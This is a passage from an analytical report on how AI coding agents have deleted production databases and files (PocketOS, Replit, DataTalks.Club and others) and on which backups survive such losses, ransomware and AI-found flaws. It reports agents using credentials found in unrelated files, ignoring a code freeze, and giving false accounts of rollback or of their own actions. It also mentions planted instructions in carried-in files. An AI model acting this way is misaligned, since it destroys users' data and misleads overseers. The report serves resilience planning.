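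Expiry dates are the best answer to this, because access then shrinks unless someone renews it. The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every request, forbid agents to change their own privileges, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. These measures depend on routine administration, which can fail, for example, when someone renews a permission without asking why the agent needs it, or when a project ends and its token stays valid.

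## What agents have deleted, and which copies survived

PocketOS lost its production database for three days in April 2026 after an agent used a token left in a file. In several accidents like this, the agent destroyed the original and the nearest copies but missed one further away, which gives a rough idea of how far a backup has to be from the live data.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April an agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

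The agent hit a credential problem in staging and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to call Railway's volumeDelete command. The token gave access to the whole account, and the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. It also quoted one of its rules, which banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. A call to Railway's API isn't a Git command, so the rule as quoted didn't clearly cover what the agent did, although Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*,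 treats it as a rule the agent ignored. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model generates such a reply afterwards from the conversation.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. The older API route that the agent used had no delay, so it deleted the volume immediately.

After the deletion, PocketOS could not use its backups either. According to Crane, Railway stored them so close to the database that the same command erased them. In Abdelwahab's milder account, the deletion cascaded from the volume to its backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

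PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane began rebuilding the bookings from calendars, emails and records from Stripe, the payment company. After more than 30 hours, Railway still hadn't told PocketOS whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which left large gaps.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Early stories that describe the loss as permanent predate that announcement. Chandler's article of 4 May is confusing because it credits the three-month-old backup with restoring the database but also quotes Railway's Sarah Bedell saying that Railway restored the data. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got everything back.

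Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all its customers, whether or not they set up backups of their own. They are meant for events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab strongly implies that these copies saved PocketOS, but an answer on Railway's support forum mentions only "a snapshot". Whichever copy it was, the agent couldn't delete it with its token, even though that token gave the widest access Railway offers a customer.

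The copy existed throughout the outage, but PocketOS couldn't see it, test it or restore from it. Bedell said much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket. Railway resolved the problem after Crane contacted its chief executive on X. A company that relies on its provider's private copies can't confidently set a recovery time objective, because it doesn't control when the restoration starts.

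Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting a volume's backups. If both changes had been in place in April, Crane could probably have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it.

### Tables dropped inside a running database

Those changes wouldn't have helped another Railway customer, a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada. It lost its bookings, customer details and financial records when a command deleted a group of database tables and everything that depended on them. The dashboard showed no backups. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked on Railway's support forum for any way to recover the database. The thread doesn't say whether an agent ran the command.

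The customer had read Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS and asked Railway to check the same disaster backups. The answer on the forum was no, because the two cases were different. In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted a volume, and Railway had safeguards for that. In this customer's case, the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups.

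An offsite copy of the volume from the night before would presumably have contained the missing tables. It's unclear from the answer why Railway couldn't use one. Railway may not have kept older versions, or it may restore them only after failures of its own infrastructure.

The case shows a limit of the advice to give agents narrow credentials. A database password gives access to only one database, whereas the PocketOS token gave access to the control plane, but an agent with that password could still have run the command that emptied docrocket-mad's tables. Recovery would have been harder than it was for PocketOS, because the provider's safeguards detect deleted volumes, and a volume whose database has lost its tables still appears healthy.

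The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before restarting anything. At the end of the thread, they were trying to rebuild the tables from the write-ahead log, where the database records each change before making it. They suggested that Railway block such commands by default or automatically export each database to separate storage. The export would protect more, because it would also help if the data were lost another way.

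### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and hosts software. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

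The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. Someone who believed the agent might have given up, or started again and overwritten recoverable data. After a deletion, staff should ask the storage provider what is left and check for themselves, because the agent's answer may be a guess.

Replit responded by automatically separating its customers' development and production databases. It also improved its rollback systems and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

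DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its production database in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with the course platform. According to Chandler, the agent created duplicates by mistake, and when it tried to delete them, it also deleted the production database. The agent was using Terraform, which creates and destroys cloud resources to match a written description, so a single command can remove everything in the description.

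In *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, NewMaxx (2026) reposted a headline from that March that almost certainly refers to the same accident. According to the headline, two and a half years of records were lost, along with the snapshots. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, and AWS restored the data within 24 hours. If the snapshots were deleted, AWS must have held another copy that the agent's commands didn't remove.

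Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run Terraform's destructive commands. According to Chandler, Grigorev added safeguards, none of which changed the agent. He made more backups in more places, tested restores daily, and turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletions until someone switches it off. An agent with enough rights could switch off deletion protection, so the extra backups are the stronger measure, provided that some are stored outside the account.

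### Folders on personal computers

Agents have also deleted files on the machines they run on, where they often have the same rights as the user. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a second copy of a software project. Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the working project and deleted the files there.

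Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 were in the old copy, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so the developer had little chance of stopping it in time. The agent reported that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

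The developer was using Git, which stores earlier versions of a project's files in a folder inside the project, so the script damaged that history too. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. This account comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and nobody has independently confirmed the numbers.

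In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, a service that keeps folders on several devices identical. Dropbox normally copies deletions to every device, as a replica does, so having the files in a second location would probably not have saved them. They probably survived because Dropbox also keeps deleted files for a while, a feature known as soft delete.

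Similar reports continue to appear. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a developer who was working on protection against this kind of accident. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo its own error.

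OpenAI's agents have deleted users' files, as Anthropic's have. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking the company's Codex agent to remove unnecessary files from one project. The agent began deleting files across the whole drive, and the user lost about 700 gigabytes. Another user in the thread reports losing tens of projects that had no backup.

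### A television series and a disputed cause

The finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared in October 2026, about five weeks before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the first report, from the newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company gave an AI agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and that the agent deleted the whole project. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI.

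TV4 investigated the reported deletion of a reality show's season and found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The story spread quickly as another case of an agent deleting data. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) opened by comparing it to the PocketOS deletion, although its subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

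TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and the unnamed sources may too, but only TV4 has given its account on the record and backed it with an investigation. The case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent unless better evidence appears. It is still useful evidence about backups, because they fail in the same way whoever deletes the original.

The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The company lost many hundreds of days of work, according to Aftonbladet, but it still had the footage, which it couldn't have reshot because nobody could restage the contest.

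### Would a separate account have been enough?

The table lists the main cases. Its last column shows whether a working backup in a separate account would have survived, assuming the agent had no credential for that account.

| Case | Data deleted | Other copies | Could the agent reach them? | What restored the data | Separate account enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Live database | Apparently Replit's rollback data | Unknown | Lemkin's own recovery | Yes |
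| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Live database, apparently with snapshots | Snapshots in the account; apparently another copy at AWS | Snapshots yes, AWS's copy no | AWS, within 24 hours | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Live database | Backups tied to the volume; Railway's own copies | Tied backups yes, Railway's copies no | Railway, after three days | Yes |
| Dropped tables, 2026 (cause unknown) | All tables in one group | None set up | Not applicable | Unknown; the customer was attempting recovery | Yes |
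| 48,000 files, 2026 | Live project | Git history inside the project | Yes | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | Yes |
| *The Challenge*, 2026 (TV4 blames a person) | Finished edit | A failed backup; raw footage | Not applicable | Editors working from the raw footage | Yes, if the backup worked |
| Baude, 2026 | Lecture notes and syllabus | Dropbox | Synced files yes, Dropbox's retained copy apparently no | Dropbox | Yes |

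A separate online copy would have been enough in each of these cases. For PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a nightly backup in another account would have limited the loss to a day's work, and neither would have depended on its provider's support desk. A daily export to separate storage would have saved most of the dropped tables. The developer who lost 48,000 files could have saved them by pushing the project to a remote Git repository, because the script deleted only files on the disk.

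Offline copies would have survived too, but PocketOS's three-month-old backup shows how little an old copy helps a business whose bookings change every hour.

The assumption about credentials matters because the PocketOS agent took its token from a file unrelated to its task. It could have used a backup account's token as easily if one had been in another file it could read.

On a personal computer, a script that follows links can also reach a plugged-in USB drive or a cloud folder on the desktop. For someone with a single laptop, unplugging the backup drive may be simpler than managing a second account properly.

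An undeletable copy in the same account would probably have worked for DataTalks.Club too, because deleting a database with Terraform doesn't delete a backup under a compliance lock. *The Challenge* needed a restore test, because an undeletable copy wouldn't have helped if the backup software had failed before saving anything.

These cases are evidence that keeping backups in separate accounts protects against accidents, but they are much weaker evidence that it protects against anything that sets out to destroy the backups. The agents were trying to fix a credential, remove duplicates or renumber pages. None of them looked for other copies to delete, as an attacker who wants a ransom would, and the damage went no further than the command or script they ran.

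The sample is also skewed, because journalists pick up stories with an agent that apologized and an angry founder, while companies have reasons to keep quiet about losses they never recovered from. The people with the worst outcomes in the table and on OpenAI's forum had no usable second copy, and an ordinary backup would have given them one.

### What 547 reported failures can show

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ASE 2026, covers a broader sample. It draws on GitHub issues, the public reports users file when software misbehaves, from 13 repositories for coding tools and models, including Claude Code.

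The study started with 16,586 issues. Three language models reviewed them, and a majority labeled 789 as likely safety failures. Al Hasan and two other annotators then read those 789 and threw out setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs that had done no operational harm. That left 547 confirmed failures.

The annotators recorded the type of failure in each report, what the user had wanted, what the agent did and how bad the consequences were. To check consistency, the two additional annotators independently coded sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with Al Hasan's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are very high, but the sets were small and the annotators had trained together on 100 issues beforehand.

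Of the 547 failures, 134 were destructive operations, in which an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. Data loss was a consequence in 170, a higher number because agents can also lose data in other ways, such as by corrupting a file. In one report, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and compromised 23 days of work.

In 221 reports, the agent broke an explicit instruction. This was the most common failure, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found in their smaller collection of file accidents. In 86 reports, including some of those 221, the agent made an unsupported claim about what it had done, such as saying it had reverted a change when it hadn't. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of what it has deleted.

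Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures high or critical. Critical meant immediate and irreversible harm, and high meant severe harm that could be repaired with a lot of work. The ratings don't show how many users had a backup, and the study's categories don't cover where any other copies were, so we can't tell from the study how many of the 170 losses a separate account would have prevented.

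### Why the reports give no failure rate

Of the 16,586 complaints screened, 547 (3.3 percent) passed. This percentage is not the rate at which agents fail dangerously. Calculating that rate would require the number of tasks agents attempted, including those that went well, and people don't file issues about tasks that went well.

The number of confirmed reports depends on four quantities:

confirmed reports = tasks × failure rate × share reported × share kept by the screening

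The study gives only the number of confirmed cases, 134, which is equally consistent with very different rates of destructive operations. If users reported one destructive operation in ten and the screening kept every report, those cases would represent 1,340 real ones. That would be about one in every 7,500 tasks if agents had carried out 10 million tasks, or about one in 750,000 if they had carried out a billion.

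People are also more likely to report losing a month's work than losing a temporary file, so the finding that nearly 60 percent of failures were high or critical probably overstates how severe a typical failure is. Companies may deal with accidents privately, which would hide some of the most expensive ones. The screening was designed to avoid false alarms, so it probably discarded some real failures that users had described poorly.

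Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge most of these limits, but some of their findings go further than the data allows. They write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", partly because bug fixing and setup work account for over 65 percent of the incidents, but developers may just give agents more of that work. Their better evidence is that about 65 percent of the reported failures in bug fixing and 68 percent of those in setup were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half for documentation and for optimising code. An agent with permission to change a system plausibly does more damage when it fails, but this comparison doesn't show how often it fails.

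The same problem affects comparisons between products. Claude Code appears most often in the reports, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and its busy issue tracker. The reports often omit the model version, so they can't show whether newer models delete less. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Chandler cites this figure as evidence of an increase, but the number of people using agents was also growing, so a rising count doesn't show that agents are getting worse.

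The companies that run agents could calculate how often agents delete data, because their logs also cover the sessions in which nothing went wrong. To calculate how often data is permanently lost, they would also have to ask users what they got back. A log of the PocketOS session, for example, would show the deleted database but not its recovery three days later.

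## Whether isolation holds against a determined attacker or a capable agent

Ransomware gangs look for backups to destroy, which the agents in these accidents didn't do. Ransomware attacks are therefore a better guide to how well a barrier would hold against a hostile person, or against a skilled agent that treats the barrier as an obstacle to its task.

### How often attackers reach the backups

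The most detailed figures come from a survey funded by the security company Sophos. In early 2024, the research agency Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports that 94 percent said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and that 57 percent of those attempts succeeded. Attackers therefore compromised the backups of about 54 percent of the victims.

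Attackers' success rate ranged from 30 percent in IT, technology and telecoms to 79 percent in energy and utilities. Adam suggests that technology companies may protect their backups better or notice intruders sooner, and that energy companies may face more advanced attackers.

Companies that sell backup products have run similar surveys. Computer Weekly reported one by Veeam in 2025, Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust* covers one that Object First sponsored, and Rubrik published its own in 2025.

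| Source | What the figure counts | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Victims who said criminals tried to compromise their backups | 94% | Sophos |
| Computer Weekly | Attacks aimed at the backup repository | 89% | Veeam |
| Digitalisation World | Victims in the past two years whose backup data attackers targeted at least once | 96% | Object First |
| Rubrik | Respondents who said attackers partly compromised their backup and recovery systems | 74% | Rubrik |
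| Rubrik | Respondents who said attackers completely compromised them | 35% | Rubrik |

These numbers depend a good deal on wording. An organisation that fought off ten attacks in two years counts toward the 96 percent if one of them touched its backups. Rubrik's two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents must be in both groups. Veeam also found that attackers modified or deleted about a third of the repositories they targeted. That is well below Adam's 57 percent, perhaps because "modified or deleted" is narrower than "compromised".

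All four sponsors profit from worry about backups, but investigators who sell something else describe the same behaviour. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Ransomware groups targeted backup systems, login services and the software that manages virtual machines, and they deleted backups from cloud storage.

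Many victims still recover. The consultancy S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, and 69 percent of victims had mostly workable means of restoring their data, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether recovery is getting easier. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, 66 percent of those with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54 percent a year earlier. But in a 2026 survey of 700 people that Object First (2026) commissioned, 39 percent of victims got back at least three quarters of their data, down from 57 percent in 2024. These results could both be right, because the first survey measured whether victims used backups and the second measured how much data they got back.

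These surveys are good evidence that ordinary connected backups are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often attackers defeat backups that no one is able to change or delete. In Object First's survey, only 16 percent of respondents said their storage stopped everyone, including the most privileged administrator, from changing or deleting backups. If that is typical, most of the backups that attackers ruined had no such protection.

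### Code Spaces and UniSuper

Code Spaces hosted source code for software developers and ran on AWS. In June 2014 someone got into its AWS control panel, flooded the company's service with traffic and left a ransom note in the panel, according to Network Computing's *Code Spaces*. When staff began changing passwords, the intruder, who had already created another account, noticed and started deleting servers, storage and backups.

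Code Spaces did not survive the attack. Its statement, reproduced in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (2014), says the attack took 12 hours and partly or completely deleted most of its data, backups, machine configurations and "offsite backups". Customers could still export their Git repositories and some older ones, but every backup of them was gone.

Code Spaces noticed the attack while it was happening but could not stop it, because the intruder had the same access as the staff and could act faster. The offsite copies were also exposed, since they were accessible from the same control panel.

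UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its systems in May 2024 with no attacker involved. Google staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up one of the fund's private clouds in early 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The system filled in a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because Google's warnings covered only deletions customers had requested.

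In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. Google later said the damage was in two zones of a single region. Either way, one subscription covered both duplicates. The fund's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

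The two companies also emphasize different backups. UniSuper says backups at another provider limited the data loss. Google says backups in its own file storage in the same region also survived, and that these and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. If so, a separate service at the same provider might have been enough this time. But UniSuper couldn't have known beforehand which of Google's services a mistake at Google would affect, and a copy at another company doesn't depend on any of them.

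Tighter permissions, such as requiring a second person in a different account to delete backups, could well have saved Code Spaces. They would not have helped UniSuper, because the deletion came from the provider's side.

### What crosses an air gap

A tape in a vault would have survived both events, but attackers have crossed air gaps. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and someone most likely carried it in on one, perhaps without knowing. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

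GoldenJackal, an espionage group, has similarly targeted air-gapped government systems, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). The group used one set of tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a newer set against a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. These tools also relied on USB drives that staff moved between connected and isolated machines.

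In both cases data crossed only by hand, as Shirey's definition of an air gap requires. The definition also requires the transfer to be "under human control", and that condition failed because whoever carried the drive controlled where it went but not everything that was on it.

The two attacks had different aims, which matters for anyone protecting records. GoldenJackal wanted documents, so its tools had to get into the isolated machine and get the stolen files out. Stuxnet only had to get in, because its designers had built the instructions into it and it could do its damage without reporting back to them.

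An air gap around a running network therefore protects better against theft than against destruction. A government office that blocks all data from leaving its isolated network may keep its secrets but still lose its files. A data diode that points into a vault has the same weakness because it blocks only outbound data.

Data theft is harder to repair because an offline copy can't reverse it. DLA Piper reports confirmed theft in 80 percent of the ransomware cases that S-RM handled. Paying the thieves doesn't reliably help either. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the usual advice, that thieves would delete the data if paid, turned out to be wrong.

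### A tape on a shelf and an attacker who waits

Stuxnet and GoldenJackal both attacked computers that were switched on. A tape on a shelf runs no software, so any malware on it does nothing until someone loads the tape. An attacker who wants to destroy the data has to enter the building, wait for staff to load the tape, or corrupt the records before staff copy them.

Attackers can wait. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days.

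Under the hospital group's three-week tape rotation, staff who discover an intruder 14 days after the damage began still have a clean set. If they discover the intruder after 122 days, every set contains the damage, even though the tapes were never connected for more than a few hours.

Many organisations would be in that position. Brown (2025), in *The Ransomware Reality*, surveyed 400 IT professionals in North America, and about 70 percent said their standard policy was to keep no backup older than eight weeks. The backup company Cohesity distributes the survey, but this finding doesn't obviously help it sell its products. Keeping backups for a long time looks at least as important as disconnecting them when the attacker is patient.

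Finished records are much easier to defend. If the group wrote the trial scans to tape in 2023, checked them and never needed to write to that tape again, an intruder who arrives in 2026 can't have altered them, though the tape is still at risk whenever someone loads it.

An old backup can contain the malware that made the restore necessary, so restoring it can reinfect the system. In Brown's survey, which allowed several answers, 24 percent of respondents named reinfection from an old backup copy as an initial point of compromise in a recent attack, and 30 percent named the backup infrastructure. The risk of reinfection is another reason to restore to a separate machine first.

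### An agent inside the gap

Companies can run downloadable AI models on their own hardware, so an agent can work on a network that has no outside connection. The air gap then separates the agent from the internet but not from the data on that network.

This arrangement helps keep records secret, because an outsider can't send the agent instructions over the internet and the agent can't email patient histories to anyone outside. But the agent can misread a task as easily as PocketOS's agent did, and delete every disk its permissions cover. The customer may also have fewer backups to restore from, because an isolated network has no hosting company keeping copies the customer doesn't know about.

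Outsiders can still influence an agent on an isolated network through files that staff carry in, since a document on a USB drive can contain planted instructions just as a web page can. Stuxnet's designers had to study the equipment at Natanz in detail beforehand, because nobody could control the malware once it was inside. A hijacked agent, by contrast, could find out for itself what is on the network. Intruders on ordinary networks have already begun to use the AI tools they find there. Kutscher describes malware that checked infected machines for such tools and used them to search for configuration files.

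An isolated network with an agent on it needs its own backups that the agent can't reach, just as a connected network does. An air-gapped network is cut off from the outside world, but an organisation can't assume that its backups are also cut off from the network.

### When an agent asks for the disk

Josefowitz's test for an air gap is that nobody should be able to overcome the gap without physical manipulation. A gap that passes works against agents because they can't move cables, though they can ask a person to do it.

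An agent's request for access may be sincere and still lead to the loss of archived records. For example, an agent at the hospital group might find that some of the live trial scans no longer match their checksums. It asks a technician to fetch the archive drive and leave it connected overnight so that it can repair them. The technician does, but the agent's script copies in the wrong direction and replaces the good scans with the damaged ones.

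There are no good figures on how often people grant requests like this, but people do give access to strangers who ask convincingly. Voice phishing, in which an attacker telephones and pretends to be someone else, accounted for 11 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to software flaws. Some of these attackers called IT help desks and got staff to help them past extra login checks. A technician is probably less suspicious of an assistant that the hospital installed and that has been right all week than of a stranger.

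The safest rule is that an agent's request alone is never enough to take a disk out of storage. The person responsible for the records checks why the disk is needed, decides whether to release it, and enters the decision in the custody log. Only one of the offline copies leaves the vault. Staff turn on its write-protect switch, read it on a machine the agent can't reach, and give the agent copies of the files it needs. With these steps, the agent's mistake in the hospital example would have damaged only those copies.

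### Do AI-found flaws weaken locks more than gaps?

Accounts, permissions and locks depend on software behaving as its designers intended. A model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws could therefore break through barriers that today's attackers usually bypass.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that it found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This second result may matter more for backups, since reaching a well-separated store usually takes several steps.

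In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, calls the model "a real technical advance" but says the reaction to it goes beyond what anyone knows about its effect in the field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

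Rubrik Zero Labs' *July Threat Rundown* describes GhostLock, a bug that had been in Linux for 15 years before an AI model found it. An ordinary user on an affected machine could take full control of the machine and break out of a container, a software compartment that keeps programs apart. The exploit worked 97 percent of the time. Many developers run agents in containers, so a backup program in another container on the same machine would not have been reliably isolated from the agent. The bug alone would not have given access to a vault on separate hardware in another account.

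Most attackers haven't needed flaws like that. Among the 2,158 victims in Sophos' data, 79 percent of attacks began with stolen or misused identities and 18 percent with a software flaw. Mandiant puts the share that began with a flaw at 32 percent, but it also investigates espionage and other intrusions. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. But both companies' figures cover attacks from before Mythos, and Sophos warns that attacks through flaws may increase.

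Better methods of finding software flaws threaten a locked online store more than a tape on a shelf, which has no running software to exploit. It is less clear whether they threaten the store more than a running air-gapped network. The network is harder for attackers to reach, but staff have to carry in every update by hand, so an attack that does get across may be able to exploit flaws that a cloud provider fixed months earlier. Locked storage that a company runs in its own server room may have both weaknesses, because it is connected and depends on the company's staff to install updates.

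A rough calculation shows when this should change a decision. The earlier example put the chance of someone or something misusing a credential that can delete three copies at 0.5 percent a year. Suppose 0.4 points of that are accidents and 0.1 are deliberate attacks. With *a* and *d* for those two chances, and *q* for the chance that an extra copy fails in each kind of event:

P(total loss) ≈ *a* × *q*(accident) + *d* × *q*(attack)

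| Extra copy | Fails in an accident | Fails in an attack | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked online copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 0.024% |
| Tape, seldom tested | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.05% |
| Tape, tested regularly | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 0.01% |
| Locked copy and seldom-tested tape | Both must fail | Both must fail | 0.0024% |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two copies fail independently. On these figures, the seldom-tested tape becomes the better choice only if attackers defeat the lock more than about 46 percent of the time. For the regularly tested tape, the threshold is 6 percent. What Mythos can do is therefore a fairly good reason to prefer tape for an organisation that tests its tapes properly, but little reason for one that neglects them.

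### If the encryption itself proves weak

Encryption depends on mathematics as well as software, and a capable model might find a weakness in the mathematics too. That wouldn't necessarily make every encrypted backup readable, because backup programs normally encrypt the data with one kind of algorithm and may use a different kind to protect the key or the connection. A weakness in one kind could leave the other secure.

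If a weakness did affect backups, it would threaten their secrecy, but the tapes would still hold every scan. The hospital group could copy its tapes again with stronger encryption, but that would not protect a copy someone had already stolen. This is a reason to guard encrypted tapes as carefully as readable ones if their data will still be sensitive in twenty years.

Online storage systems also use cryptography to check who is making a request, so an attacker who could forge an administrator's proof of identity could act as that administrator without stealing a password. A compliance lock would still prevent the attacker from deleting the data, unless they could also impersonate the provider's staff or close the account. An organisation can prepare by listing which algorithms protect its backups, their keys and its administrators' logins, and asking its provider how quickly it could replace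 each one.

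## What disconnection costs in availability, freshness and legal compliance

Storing data on a tape in a vault keeps it out of an agent's reach, but also makes it unavailable to a doctor who needs it this afternoon. After a disaster, an organisation that relies on a disconnected copy waits longer for its data and loses any work done since the copy was made. If the copy contains personal data, European law may also require the organisation to delete some of it, which is difficult when the copy is offline or locked.

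### How long a restore takes

A restore can't be faster than the drives that read the tapes:

reading time = volume ÷ (number of drives × speed of one drive)

If the hospital group had to restore 200 terabytes using four drives for LTO, a widely used tape format, reading the data at top speed would take about 35 hours. LTO Program's *LTO-10® TECHNOLOGY* gives that speed as 400 megabytes a second per drive for uncompressed data in the current generation, or 1.6 gigabytes a second for four drives. HPE lists its smaller half-height drives at 300 megabytes a second, and four of those would take 46 hours. A single full-size drive would take almost six days.

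Data that compresses well comes off the tape faster. But medical scans are often compressed already, and a drive can't usefully compress data that the backup software has encrypted, so it's safer to plan on 400 megabytes a second.

The 35-hour figure also holds only if all four drives stay busy. Each drive reads one cartridge at a time, so the restore time depends on how staff spread the data across cartridges when they wrote it.

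| How staff stored the 200 TB | Cartridges | Reading time with four drives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 TB on each cartridge | 8 | 35 hours |
| 30 TB cartridges, filled in turn | 7 | 42 hours |
| 40 TB cartridges, filled in turn | 5 | 56 hours |

With the 40 TB cartridges, the drives finish reading the first four cartridges after 28 hours. One drive then reads the fifth while the other three sit idle. Filling every cartridge saves money on tape but slows the restore, and larger cartridges slow it further. IBM's LTO-10 drive is no faster than its LTO-9 drive, although a 30 TB LTO-10 cartridge holds 1.67 times as much as an LTO-9 cartridge.

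Reading is also only part of the work. The other times in this example are invented:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Fetch the tapes from the vault | 4 |
| Read 200 TB | 35 |
| Check the files and test the databases | 12 |
| Rebuild the servers and reconnect users | 8 |
| Total | 59 |

Staff could save a few hours by rebuilding the servers while the drives are reading. Even so, the hospital group would be without its data for more than two days, nearly as long as the three days PocketOS waited for Railway. If the group's recovery time objective is four hours, buying more drives won't help, because the trip to the vault alone takes four hours. A network connection of 10 gigabits a second would also lengthen the reading from 35 hours to 44, because it carries at most 1.25 gigabytes a second.

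A cloud archive avoids a trip to the storage site but isn't always faster. According to AWS's *Understanding archive retrieval options*, standard requests to Deep Archive, its storage class for rarely needed data, typically finish within 12 hours, and the cheaper bulk requests within 48. AWS can restore one to two petabytes a day per account, but warns that restoring hundreds of terabytes or tens of millions of files may take longer than usual. It handles 1,000 restore requests a second, so the requests alone for 50 million small files would take nearly 14 hours.

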